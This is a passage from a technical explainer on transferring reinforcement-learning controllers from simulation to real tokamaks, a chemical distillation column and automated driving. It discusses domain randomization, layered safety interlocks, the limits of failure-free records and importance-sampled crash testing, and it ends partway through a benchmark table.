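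Other properties of the plasma vary between discharges, and the controller cannot measure them directly. To account for this, the team used domain randomization, drawing new values for the plasma's electrical resistance, pressure and current distribution at the start of each simulated run and keeping them fixed until it ended. The policy never received these values, so it had to learn responses to the measurements that worked across the whole range. The ranges came from experimental data. The training involved no trial and error on TCV, but it relied on earlier experiments there.

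Domain randomization helps when engineers know what varies and roughly by how much. Where the team knew the simulator was wrong, they instead used rewards and early stops to keep the policy away from those conditions, which they call "learned-region avoidance". This method can't handle errors that nobody has noticed. For example, TCV's power supplies can get stuck at zero current when a coil's current changes direction and the requested voltage is too low. Instead of modeling this fault in detail, the team lowered the reward for coil currents near zero, and the policy learned to avoid the fault by using higher voltages when it reversed a current.

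### Results on TCV

In the first demonstration, the controller changed the plasma's current, height, shape and position over about a second. The team considered it reasonable for errors to be up to 2 centimetres in shape and 5,000 amperes in current. The table gives root-mean-square errors, a type of average that gives large errors more weight.

| Plasma on TCV | Shape error (cm) | Current error (amperes) |
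|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 0.75 | 620 |
| Very tall plasma (growth rate 1,400 per second) | 1.6 | 1,200 |
| Shape proposed for ITER, with extra heating | 1.4 | 2,600 |
| Reversed D shape | 1.3 | 3,500 |
| "Snowflake", with two X-points close together | 0.65 | 500 |

All of these errors are within the limits the team set. The shape errors are calculated from a reconstruction that is typically accurate to about 1 centimetre, so the differences between the smallest values mean little. For the snowflake, the X-points were 3.7 centimetres from their targets, considerably more than the overall shape error suggests. Another policy held two separate plasmas in the vessel for 200 milliseconds.

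These results show that a policy trained only in simulation can control a real plasma, but it took several attempts. In his talk, Tracey said that deployment "mostly just worked", but also that the team had to revise the reward to achieve stability and upgrade the simulator before they got a successful policy. The phrase "without retuning" therefore applies only to the finished policies.

Some policies also settled slightly off target. A policy with a memory could correct a persistent error, but Degrave and colleagues worried that it would adapt too closely to the simulator. Tracey and colleagues used a simpler method, giving the policy the average error in plasma current since the start of the run. This greatly reduced the persistent error in simulation but made the shape slightly less accurate. Together, their changes to training improved simulated shape accuracy by up to 65%, and they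 report that new experiments on TCV confirmed the simulation results. Tracey was more cautious in the talk, warning against treating simulation results as truth and calling for more work on transferring policies to the machine.

### A gap found on DIII-D and repaired in simulation

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025; published in *Nuclear Fusion* in 2026) brought the approach to DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego. Their policies sent inputs 4,000 times a second to the power electronics of 18 coils. Unlike the TCV simulator, theirs also computed how heat moved through the plasma. A training run stopped if the plasma was more than 16 centimetres from its target. Training one controller took less than a day.

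For the first set of controllers, the simulated plasma started each run at a random temperature and received no external heating. This saved computing time and exposed the policy to both hot and cool plasmas. But the plasma cooled and lost pressure during every run, so training included few examples of a plasma that stayed at high pressure.

The consequence appeared in shot (discharge) 201382, which had more heating than the reference case used for training. Pressure pushes a ring of plasma outward, so the coils have to push it back. The policy kept the plasma's centre on target, but its coil currents were 15% lower in total, and the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. A second controller had trained on a reference case with only short bursts of 2 megawatts of heating. Its errors grew under a continuous 7.5 megawatts on the machine and disappeared once the heating was off. In tests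 at different heating levels, the errors in shape and centre rose with the pressure.

The team then treated pressure differently when training a second set of controllers. They multiplied measured temperature and density profiles by a random factor of up to 4 and kept them fixed for the whole run. The policy could now learn to hold a plasma at a constant high pressure. On the machine, the new controllers held the shape within 1.5 centimetres and the centre within 1 centimetre. Over 11 shots, one of them kept the average distance between the boundary and its target mostly below 1.2 centimetres. Changes in heating no longer visibly moved the centre or the X-point.

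The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the new controllers also trained on more recorded starting states (2,230, compared with 119 and 1,898 for the first two) and used fewer sensors. But the errors that disappeared were the ones that had grown with pressure, which supports the team's explanation.

The remaining error was in the X-point's height, which was typically off by about 4 centimetres, while its horizontal error was only 0.4 centimetres. The height depends on how the current is distributed near the plasma's edge, which the training had not controlled, so a further fix would have to start with that part of the simulator.

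Simulation did not reveal the pressure problem in advance, so the team needed real shots to find it. They tested the policy at the end of shots, after the conventional controller had run the main experiment, so that a failure would not spoil other researchers' data, though it could still cause a disruption. The first test lasted only half a second, and the team kept DIII-D's fast vertical stabiliser running. In the next, the policy ran for three seconds, longer than any training run, and the team switched the stabiliser off partway through without losing control quality.

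### A sensor error that two simulators missed

DIII-D's magnetic sensors sometimes fail, so Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, also randomized which sensors were available. Each of 114 sensors had a 30% chance of being switched off at the start of each simulated run. During the real experiments, 33 of them (29%) were unavailable.

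The team simulated those 33 failures across 120 plasma shapes. The policy trained with a random 10% of sensors missing had an average shape error of 5.4 centimetres, while the one trained with 30% missing had 4.1. At 50% the average was slightly better, at 3.9, but for some shapes the policy lost the intended type of plasma altogether. A policy trained with exactly those 33 sensors missing had an average error of 3.4 centimetres, 0.7 less than the 30% policy, which was trained to handle any pattern of failures.

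The policy had to work in the training simulator before the real discharges, and the team also compared its performance in a second, independent simulator. In one of the two real discharges, the X-point was 6.91 centimetres from its target, compared with 1.03 and 2.76 centimetres in the two simulators. The overall shape error was smaller in the real discharge, at 3.41 centimetres against 4.02 and 4.50 in the simulators, so checking only the average shape would have missed the larger X-point error.

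Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw magnetic readings contain a constant offset. The conventional controller relies on a reconstruction program that engineers have calibrated to correct for such offsets, but the policy reads the sensors directly. The policy was trained with noise, but that noise averaged to zero, so it did not prepare the policy for a constant offset. Adding a random offset to each sensor's readings and keeping it fixed throughout a simulated run might help, though it would reduce accuracy somewhat.

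The conventional controller was also more accurate in the second simulator, with shape errors of 1.9 to 2.7 centimetres, compared with 3.4 to 4.5 for the learned policy. The policy's main advantage is that it keeps working with missing sensors without any adjustment.

### Mapping failures with 1,024 simulated discharges

A few successful shots give little information about where a controller will fail. Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* with a simulation campaign for EAST, a tokamak in China. Their policy starts with a small plasma that touches the inner wall. It has to raise the current and density, enlarge the plasma, and detach it from the wall by forming one X-point above and another below. It then has to hold this configuration until the 1.2-second run ends.

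Detaching the plasma risks failure, and a policy that left it against the wall would still collect a steady reward, so the policy could easily have never learned the task. The team therefore added an extra point per step once the plasma had detached, as much as perfect tracking could earn.

They tested the finished policy on 1,024 combinations of values for 11 targets, including current, density, size and shape. They chose the combinations with a Sobol sequence, which spreads a limited number of points evenly and avoids the clusters and gaps of purely random sampling. Even a grid with only two values for each target would have needed 2,048 runs.

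| Target current (thousand amperes) | Runs | Formed the configuration | Held it for at least 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 | 341 | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 | 341 | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 | 342 | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 1,024 | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The overall figure of 86% hides a sharp drop at high currents. The team found that the current and the plasma's minor radius, half the width of its cross-section, were by far the best predictors of whether the configuration would form. Success is likely if

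minor radius in cm > 0.20448 × current in thousand amperes − 37.83

The radius must exceed 23.5 centimetres at a current of 300,000 amperes and 33.7 centimetres at 350,000 amperes. Every target in the test exceeded the first limit, and the largest was 36 centimetres. An operator can use this rule to reject a risky combination of current and radius before trying it in a real discharge.

The campaign also recorded why each run ended. Some of the conditions that end a run indicate serious trouble in the plasma, such as an edge safety factor below 2. Others indicate only poor tracking, such as a current more than 50,000 amperes off target. A failure on the map would therefore not necessarily have been a disruption on EAST.

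The map also does not show whether a limit comes from the policy or the machine. Adishchev and colleagues believe that, without external heating, a high current in a small plasma may be physically impossible or beyond EAST's equipment. If so, more training would not help. About a quarter of the runs below 300,000 amperes did not hold the configuration to the end, so their conclusion that everything in this range is "reliably reachable" is too generous for an operator who needs the plasma to last.

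Every run began from the same plasma, and the team ran each combination only once, so the map does not show how the boundary between success and failure moves when the starting conditions change. The policy never ran on EAST. In simulation, it placed the X-points about 8 centimetres off target, and Adishchev and colleagues call its control quality adequate for planning discharges but "not directly applicable to the real time control".

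### Changing the physics after training

A map of failures can only be as accurate as the simulator that produced it. One way to test this is to change the simulator's physics and rerun the same policy. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) did this for a simulated tokamak the size of ITER. Their policy has to keep the stored heat and the edge safety factor on target. Twice a second, it adjusts the plasma current, the heating power and the plasma's height relative to its width.

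On the model used for training, the combined error over 100 pairs of targets was 3.17%, and the policy brought both quantities within 5% of their targets for 85 of the pairs. The researchers then tested the policy, without retraining, on two other models of heat transport, and also changed the density and the share of heating power that the plasma absorbed. The combined error was 5.30% on one model and 4.25% on the other. The changed plasma needed different settings to reach the same targets, so the policy evidently had not just memorised the right settings for each target.

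Most failures on the training model occurred when the current and heating power were already at their upper limits. In those cases the policy usually kept the stored heat on target and let the safety factor drift. The reward penalized a percentage error in stored heat more heavily than the same percentage error in the safety factor. Because the safety factor matters for stability, a designer might prefer a reward that reverses this priority.

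Another test added a constant error to the measurement of stored heat. The target was 270 megajoules. When the sensor read 50 megajoules too low, the policy raised the reading to 268, so the true value was about 318, or 18% above target. The policy responded correctly to the reading but could not detect the error. Feedback can compensate for many errors in the physics, but not for an undetected sensor error like the one suspected at DIII-D.

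These results all come from simulation and from a single training run. The two replacement models may also share errors with the original, as DIII-D's two simulators apparently did. Choi and colleagues propose starting real tests at operating points where the controller still has room to adjust its inputs, then moving gradually toward the limits. On ITER, even the gentlest of these tests would carry some risk, because the policy's lowest permitted current, 10 million amperes, is above the level at which ITER needs its disruption mitigation system.

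## Moving a distillation column from simulator to direct control

A distillation column changes far more slowly than a fusion plasma, so people have time to check each input before the plant receives it. At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, operators did this for about six months before a learned policy took direct control of two valves. The plant makes butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR until April 2022, when JSR sold the business and it became ENEOS Materials. The control-systems maker Yokogawa supplied the learning algorithm.

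### Two valves that nobody had managed to automate

A distillation column separates liquids by their boiling points. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so small changes in heat or liquid level can spoil its purity. The column at Yokkaichi runs partly on waste heat and partly on steam, which costs money to produce. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored, operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly cooling the outside air.

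The plant had already tried two standard methods. A PID controller corrects a quantity according to the size, duration and rate of change of its error. Yokogawa (2022) explains in a joint release with JSR that this method copes poorly with several disturbances at once. Advanced process control predicts the plant's response with a mathematical model and adjusts the targets of the PID controllers. Kobuchi (2025) says in *Yokogawa's AI Technology and Energy Saving* that a strongly nonlinear or unsteady process can need too many complicated models for advanced process control to work. Both methods still ran other parts of the column, so the learned policy had to work alongside them.

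In a 2026 talk reported by Control Global, Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said that the team looked for a task that still needed frequent manual work, rather than one of the loops that PID and advanced control already handled well. This choice also meant that the operators could serve as a backup, since they already ran these valves by hand every day.

### How the algorithm copes with many valves and few trials

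Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology introduced the algorithm in 2018 under the name factorial kernel dynamic policy programming.

"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits the choice of inputs valve by valve. A plant with ten valves and five settings for each has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, combinations, and a learner could try only a tiny fraction of them. With a separate policy for each valve, the algorithm has to compare only 50 settings in each state. However, each policy chooses without information about the others' next settings, so the algorithm can miss settings that work well only in combination. At Yokkaichi, two valves with five settings each gave only 25 combinations, so the splitting mattered much less than it would across a whole plant.

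As in the robot arm experiments, the kernel lets a trial with a slightly high liquid level on a cold day also improve the estimates for similar levels and temperatures. Exact kernels need much more computation as data accumulate, because comparing 10,000 recorded states with one another produces 100 million values. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (2020) presents a closely related algorithm that replaces the exact kernel with a faster approximation.

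Dynamic policy programming, the last part of the name, keeps the policy from changing too much in one update. In simplified form, the new probability of choosing setting u in state x is

π_new(u | x) ∝ π_old(u | x) · exp(η · A(x, u))

Here A(x, u) estimates how much better u is than the policy's average choice, and η sets the size of the update. The symbol ∝ means the algorithm rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open a valve or leave it alone, and opening it scores 2 points better in a few noisy trials. With η = 0.5, the odds of opening change from 1:1 to e:1, or about 2.7:1, so the probability rises from 50% to 73%. If opening it scores 2 points worse in the next few trials, the probability falls back to 50%. An algorithm that always chose the setting with the best latest estimate would have gone from always opening the valve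 to never opening it. Gradual updates let some of the noise cancel out, so the method can learn a stable policy from few trials.

The group tested its algorithms on a simulated plant that makes vinyl acetate from acetic acid, ethylene and oxygen. *Synthesizing Chemical Plant Operation Procedures* (2019) describes the process, which has eight sections, including a reactor and a distillation column. The plant recycles unused ethylene and acetic acid, so a disturbance in one section can return to it later through the others. In the 2019 study's experiment, a learning program read seven sensor values and adjusted a single pressure target. The 2020 study attempted to control the whole plant. Its algorithm learned a stable policy that increased production and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art method. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process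 control* (2022), a follow-up by Zhu, Takami and colleagues, aimed to make the policy improve steadily even when engineers had chosen the algorithm's settings badly.

The algorithm received no equations for the plant in these experiments, but it practised on a simulator built from such equations. The same was true at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa lists the small number of learning trials as an advantage, although its releases give no figure for the column. All the training trials took place in a simulator, so needing fewer of them saved computing time but did not reduce the risk to the real column.

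Reinforcement learning also does most of its computation offline, whereas optimising under uncertainty while the plant runs can require a prohibitive amount of computation, according to the survey *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024). But nothing in the update rule prevents the policy from breaking a limit. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints "a major challenge" in process control. At Yokkaichi, protection had to come from the checks before deployment and from equipment outside the policy.

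### What each stage of testing could catch

The project began in August 2020. Engineers built a dynamic simulator of the column from its design information and plant data, using software from a Yokogawa subsidiary, and trained the policy on it. They could catch a badly designed reward in simulation without spoiling any butadiene. For example, if the reward gave too much weight to saving steam, the policy might let the liquid level drift. They trained the policy further whenever they could not explain its behaviour or its energy benefit was unclear. Simulated runs could not reveal mistakes in the simulator itself.

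The team next checked the policy against past operating data to see whether its control was stable and how it responded when problems had occurred. Real records contain upsets that a simulator's designers may never have thought of, so this check can reveal absurd actions in situations the plant has already been through. It cannot show what would have happened if the plant had followed the policy. If the policy would have opened a valve at 10:00 and the operator left it closed, the measurements at 10:15 show the result of leaving it closed.

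Checks with live data added the current weather, feedstock and sensor readings. These checks could catch a wrongly connected signal or a sensor that had drifted since the old records were made. The team also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with the policy's instructions.

During the six months of human review, operators read each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. They could still stop a bad input before it reached the valves, but the column now responded to the policy's own choices, so any sim-to-real gap could show up in the column's measurements. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, operators would review about 17,500 in six months of continuous operation. Nobody could review a tokamak policy this way, since the one on DIII-D sent 4,000 inputs a second.

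Human review also has limits. Operators reject inputs that look wrong to them, so the team never sees how the column would have responded. They can also approve a series of inputs that each look reasonable but together put the column in a bad state. Typing in the inputs also adds delay, and if an operator enters a correction five minutes late, the column responds differently than it would under direct control.

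Operators also had to judge inputs that were unfamiliar but not necessarily wrong. In Yokogawa's interview *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say the policy sometimes moved the valves in ways people would never have thought of, partly because a person cannot operate two valves at once. Rejecting every unusual move would have lost some of the policy's benefit. Sakura thought the long review was worthwhile because it reduced the risk and helped operators understand the policy.

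### Limits and interlocks around the policy

In January 2022 the policy began to set the valves directly. In Sakura's words, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits constrained the policy, and the column's existing alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Operators could switch the policy off and return to conventional operation, and the companies had planned how to respond if it malfunctioned.

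An interlock might cut off the heat when the liquid level passes a fixed threshold, or prevent a pump from starting until a valve is open. It is much simpler than the safety filters used on the Crazyflie drone, which predict the next state and look for the nearest safe input. Because an interlock works the same way whether a policy, an operator or a PID controller caused the problem, the team could rely on protection that the plant already had. However, an interlock may stop production where a filter would only have adjusted a valve. It also needs a simple action that makes the plant safe. Cutting off the heat usually does this for a distillation column, but suddenly ending the current in a tokamak is itself a disruption.

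Several layers of protection are far safer than one only if they fail independently. Suppose the liquid level becomes dangerous once a year and the interlock fails to act one time in 100. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, an accident happens about once a century. Now suppose that one dangerous level in ten arises because the level sensor is stuck, and that the interlock reads the same sensor. The interlock cannot respond in those cases, so the accident rate becomes

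0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109 per year

or one accident about every nine years. Giving the interlock a sensor of its own would restore most of the protection.

The same reasoning applies to the computers. The policy's inputs at Yokkaichi pass through CENTUM VP, Yokogawa's system for running a whole plant, which also contains interlocks. A fault in CENTUM could affect both the policy and those interlocks at once. Yokogawa says that CENTUM also works with emergency shut-off devices and fire protection systems, and the plant's staff mention their own safety instrumentation. Protection against a CENTUM fault depends on how separate that equipment is from CENTUM.

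### The results and where they come from

The first continuous test ran for 35 days (840 hours), from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to Control Global, no operator took over and the column made no off-specification product. The companies were slightly more guarded in their release that year, writing that "basically, no human intervention was required".

According to the staff interview, operators phoned a manager several times during the 35 days to ask if they could stop the policy, because it was operating the valves in ways they had not expected. The run evidently continued, so the absence of a takeover partly reflects a decision to leave the policy on, although the on-specification product suggests that the decision was right. The staff also report that the policy works within 5% of the target level on either side, and they want to narrow this to about 2%.

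The companies resumed the test after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) announced the policy's formal adoption about a year after the first run. By then, the policy had operated in outside temperatures that varied by about 40 °C. Yokogawa reports 40% less steam than under manual control, but a footnote limits this to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may not be all the steam the column uses. If level control had used a tenth of the total, for example, the column would have used 4% less steam overall.

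It is also hard to tell how much of the saving came from the policy. In their commercial building trials, Luo and colleagues ran the old and new controllers on alternate days to even out the effects of weather. The Yokkaichi accounts compare the policy with earlier manual operation and do not explain how the companies allowed for differences in weather or feedstock. A 40% saving may be too large for such differences to explain entirely, but the exact figure is uncertain.

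By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, with no model-related problems according to Sakura. Its policy changed during that time, so the 840 hours and the later years are not one long test of a single policy. According to the interview, a more stable version started in April 2022, after the shutdown, and the staff were building another. The 2023 release, however, says that the same model could remain in use after modifications to the plant, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The engineers may have replaced a model that was good enough to keep, or the two accounts may refer to different shutdowns.

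All of these figures come from Yokogawa, which sells the technology, or from the plant's owners, who chose to install it. Sakura's talk was at Yokogawa's user conference. The long period of use is probably the most convincing evidence, since a manufacturer has little reason to keep a controller that regularly spoils its product. The steam figure would benefit most from independent measurement.

### What four years without a failure can show

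In four years, the policy has run through more than 1,400 days and nights, several winters, daily changes in feedstock and repeated maintenance. If it became unstable in heavy rain or after a routine cleaning, the operators would almost certainly have noticed by now.

When serious accidents are rare, four years without one gives almost no information about whether a learned policy is safer than manual control. Suppose a column like this one has a serious accident once in 1,000 years under manual control, and a learned policy makes accidents ten times as likely. The chance of four years without an accident is then 99.6% for the operators and 96.1% for the policy. Even for less serious faults, four years without one is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 16 months.

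A clean record also does not show how much of the success was due to the policy and how much to the equipment around it. If the rule-based limits had corrected 50 bad inputs, the butadiene would still have met its specification. Counts of these corrections, of alarms, and of recommendations that operators rejected during the review would be better evidence about the policy than the number of failures. None of the companies' accounts includes these counts.

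Engineers can test how the policy responds to rare faults by simulating them, for example by freezing a level sensor or jamming a valve. They can see the response in an afternoon instead of waiting years for the fault to occur. These tests cover only the faults that someone thought to include.

A long period of success can weaken one of the layers, the return to manual control, because it depends on operators who can still balance two valves by hand. An operator hired in 2023 may hardly ever have done it. Occasional practice without the policy would maintain that skill, though it would use some extra steam.

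### Aramco's gas plant and a standard product

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced a larger installation at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Several coordinated policies, trained with the same algorithm, control the removal of acid gases from natural gas. The process washes out hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive off the gases so that the solution can be reused.

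The safety precautions resembled those at Yokkaichi. Yokogawa trained the policies on a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to CENTUM VP so that the plant's existing safety functions still applied. The companies introduced the policies section by section, in three phases, until the policies controlled the core of the process. Each policy changes the conditions that the others face, so with this gradual approach engineers know where to look first if trouble appears after a new section joins. The release does not mention a period in which operators entered the recommendations by hand.

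Initial results show 10% to 15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity, steadier operation and much less manual work. Yokogawa said the detailed evaluation was still under way and gave no figures for the purity of the treated gas. Purity matters because a plant can save amine and steam by leaving more acid gas in it.

Yokogawa had been selling the technology since February 2023 as a service for edge controllers, small computers installed close to the equipment. On 17 November 2026 it announced CENTUM R7.02, a new version of its main control system that supports "AI control" and includes AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Sales began two days later.

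Building the function into CENTUM should make it easier to install, but it does not provide a simulator of the customer's own column or operators who can spend months checking recommendations. A plant that went straight from simulation to direct control would skip the stage used at Yokkaichi, in which operators tried the policy's recommendations on the real column and could refuse any of them.

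## Replacing road miles with simulated miles in automated driving

A self-driving car chooses its inputs too quickly for a person to approve each one, as the operators at Yokkaichi did, and a bad input can kill people who never agreed to be in a test. Developers therefore need strong evidence of safety before they remove the human driver. The most direct evidence is distance driven without an accident, but even human drivers cause fatal accidents so rarely that a fleet has to cover an enormous distance before an accident-free record is strong evidence.

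### How many failure-free miles are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record of this length would have had only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If the failure rate were any higher, the probability of at least one failure would have been more than 95%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the 2% limit for the robot arm's 150 trials without a collision.

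Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to cars, with each mile as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car does no worse, a fleet must drive

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars, more than any developer had at the time, would need 12.5 years for this if they drove day and night at 25 miles per hour. Three thousand cars would need five months, so a large operator could now cover the distance.

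If one person dies during the test, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes far more driving. If their true fatality rate is 20% lower, they need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. A fleet of 3,000 cars would take about 17 years to drive that far. If the rate is only 5% lower, they need 215 billion miles.

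Less serious events are common enough to measure on the road. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 3.9 million failure-free miles are enough to show that a car matches the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million to show that it matches the rate of reported crashes. A low crash rate is encouraging, but it does not show that the death rate is low, because a car could avoid nearly all minor collisions and still fail in some rare situation at high speed.

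All these figures assume that the car's chance of failure stays the same throughout the test, and every change to the policy breaks that assumption. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles, receives an update, and drives another 10 million, all without a death. If the old miles no longer count, the upper bound for the new version is 3 deaths per 10 million miles, about 27 times the human rate. The old miles still provide some evidence, because the two versions are similar. But retraining a neural network can change its response in any situation, so engineers cannot be certain that any part of its behaviour is unchanged. Developers who fix problems quickly therefore have the least road evidence about the version their cars are using.

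In a December 2025 mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything engineers know about a car before it drives. The alternative is to ask how much driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence. Suppose a car causes either 0.5 or 5 deaths per 100 million miles, and engineers initially give the worse rate a probability of 10%. After 50 million miles without a death, that probability falls to 1.2%. If they had started at 50%, it would still be 9.5%. The researcher acknowledges that the conclusion depends heavily on the starting confidence, which has to come from evidence other than road driving, possibly from simulation.

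### Making dangerous events common and correcting for it

If a simulator copies real traffic faithfully, nothing dangerous happens in most of its miles, just as on real roads. Producing a given number of crashes therefore takes as many simulated miles as real ones, although simulated miles are cheaper and hurt nobody. Engineers can reduce the number of miles needed by making dangerous events more frequent in the simulator than on real roads and then correcting the result for the difference.

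Let x be everything that happens on one trip. It has probability P(x) on real roads and q(x) in the simulator, and c(x) is 1 if the trip ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The real crash probability is

Σ P(x) · c(x) = Σ q(x) · [P(x) / q(x)] · c(x)

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the value unchanged but turns the right-hand side into an average over simulated trips. Each crash now counts as its importance weight instead of as 1. This weight is the ratio of the crash's true probability to its simulated probability. To estimate the real crash rate, engineers add up the weights of all the simulated crashes and divide by the number of simulated trips.

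Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on 1 real trip in 10,000, and the policy crashes in 2% of these cases and never otherwise. The true crash rate is then 2 per million trips. In 10,000 realistic simulated trips, engineers would expect one cut-in and probably no crash. If the simulator produces a cut-in on 1 trip in 10 instead, they can expect 1,000 cut-ins and about 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.1 = 0.001, so the estimate is

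20 × 0.001 / 10,000 = 2 per million trips

which is correct. Realistic traffic would have needed 10 million trips to produce the same 20 crashes.

The correction works only if the engineers know the true frequency. If dangerous cut-ins really happen on 1 trip in 2,000, the weight should have been 0.005, and the estimate is a fifth of what it should be. The simulator must also give every kind of crash some chance of occurring, because no weight can correct for a crash that never occurs in simulation. When a trip contains many altered events, its weight is the product of all their ratios. These products can vary so much that a few trips dominate the estimate.

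### Traffic trained to cause crashes

In real traffic, danger comes from combinations of moves by several vehicles, and there are too many combinations for engineers to set by hand how often each one occurs. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, used reinforcement learning to set these frequencies. They trained a network to control the traffic around the car under test, not the car itself. In their highway simulations, each surrounding vehicle had 33 options every tenth of a second: a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations. The vehicles normally drove as people do in recorded traffic. At selected moments, the network made one of them more likely to do something dangerous, such as cutting in.

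Feng and colleagues designed the reward to make their estimate of the true crash rate as precise as possible. A trip without a crash earned zero, and a crash earned a penalty that grew with its importance weight. The network therefore did best by making the crashes most likely on real roads frequent in the simulator, so that no single crash had a large weight. If it had simply been rewarded for crashes, it would have learned to cause whichever crash was easiest, however unlikely on a real road.

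Training was difficult because most moments in traffic contain no information about crashes. The team kept only the time steps at which a crash was realistically possible within about a second, and connected them as if they were consecutive. In a preliminary experiment, where the only goal was to cause a crash, this removed 99.3% of the steps. A standard algorithm trained on all the data made no progress on the same task.

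The table compares the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%. In ordinary traffic, this precision requires observing around 30 crashes, which takes 190 million trips at a rate of 1.58 crashes per 10 million trips.

| Test | Trips with ordinary traffic | Trips with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m (simulated) | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
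| Three-lane highway, 25 km (simulated) | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| German roundabout (simulated) | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic caused a crash on about 1 trip in 300, roughly 20,000 times the natural rate. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the result of 234 million simulated trips in ordinary traffic, both overall and for each type of crash. The same trained traffic gave an accurate estimate for a second driving system it had not trained against, using about one-thousandth as many trips as ordinary traffic needed. Developers who regularly update their cars could therefore retest each new version without first retraining the traffic.

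The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on two empty test tracks in Michigan while a computer added virtual vehicles around it and synchronised their movements with its own. The car's steering and brakes were real, but a collision with a virtual vehicle did no damage.

These two results should be treated with more caution than the simulated ones. Nobody could drive the 20-odd million ordinary trips needed to check them. By the rule of three, 156 tests can also easily miss a type of crash that happens in fewer than 2% of them. If a missed type has a large weight, the estimate will be too low, and the calculated margin of error will not reflect this. In simulation, Feng and colleagues also got an estimated crash rate that was too low when they trained the traffic on data it had generated itself, even though the traffic caused more and more crashes.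 They solved the problem by collecting the training data with a separate, fixed policy.

A developer who only wants to find failures, not estimate how often they occur, does not need weights. STARLA, a method published by Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues in 2023, searches for failures of a learned policy using a limited number of simulated runs. It recombines parts of earlier runs with a genetic algorithm and uses a machine learning model to predict which new runs are likely to fail. On simple benchmark tasks it found more failures than random testing did, but because it seeks out failures, its count does not estimate their frequency.

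### A policy that learned from 1.6 billion simulated kilometres

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple (2025) trained the driver and the traffic together through self-play, in which a policy learns by interacting with copies of itself. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. A single neural network with six million weights controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian.

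Copies of one driver would normally all behave alike, so the team gave each road user its own random mixture of rewards for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, staying in lane and obeying signals. Some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy received the mixture for the road user it was controlling but not for the others, so it had to learn to drive among neighbours without information about what they were rewarded for. The team also applied domain randomization to the eight training maps by stretching, shearing and mirroring them.

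Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, about a billion miles, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The team put the cost at less than $5 per million kilometres, so the whole run cost under $8,000. As in the work of Feng and colleagues, the algorithm skipped much of the data, up to 80%, because the policy learned almost nothing from routine driving. The policy needed the long training for difficult manoeuvres. In one diagnostic test, where road closures forced three streams of traffic to merge without signals, all the vehicles got through reliably only at the end of training.

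The billion simulated miles don't satisfy Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million because they were training miles, and the policy changed throughout and crashed often at first. The evidence about the finished policy comes from separate tests on three public benchmarks that the team did not use for training. The finished policy beat the best earlier policy on each, even though those earlier policies had been built or trained for the benchmark in question.

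| Benchmark | What it contains | Collisions | The team's analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | Routes of 1 to 3 km with hand-designed hazards | Reported only as part of all infractions | A fifth of infractions involved pedestrians or cyclists darting into the road |
| nuPlan | Short scenes from recorded driving | 15 in 1,118 scenes | None attributed to the policy |
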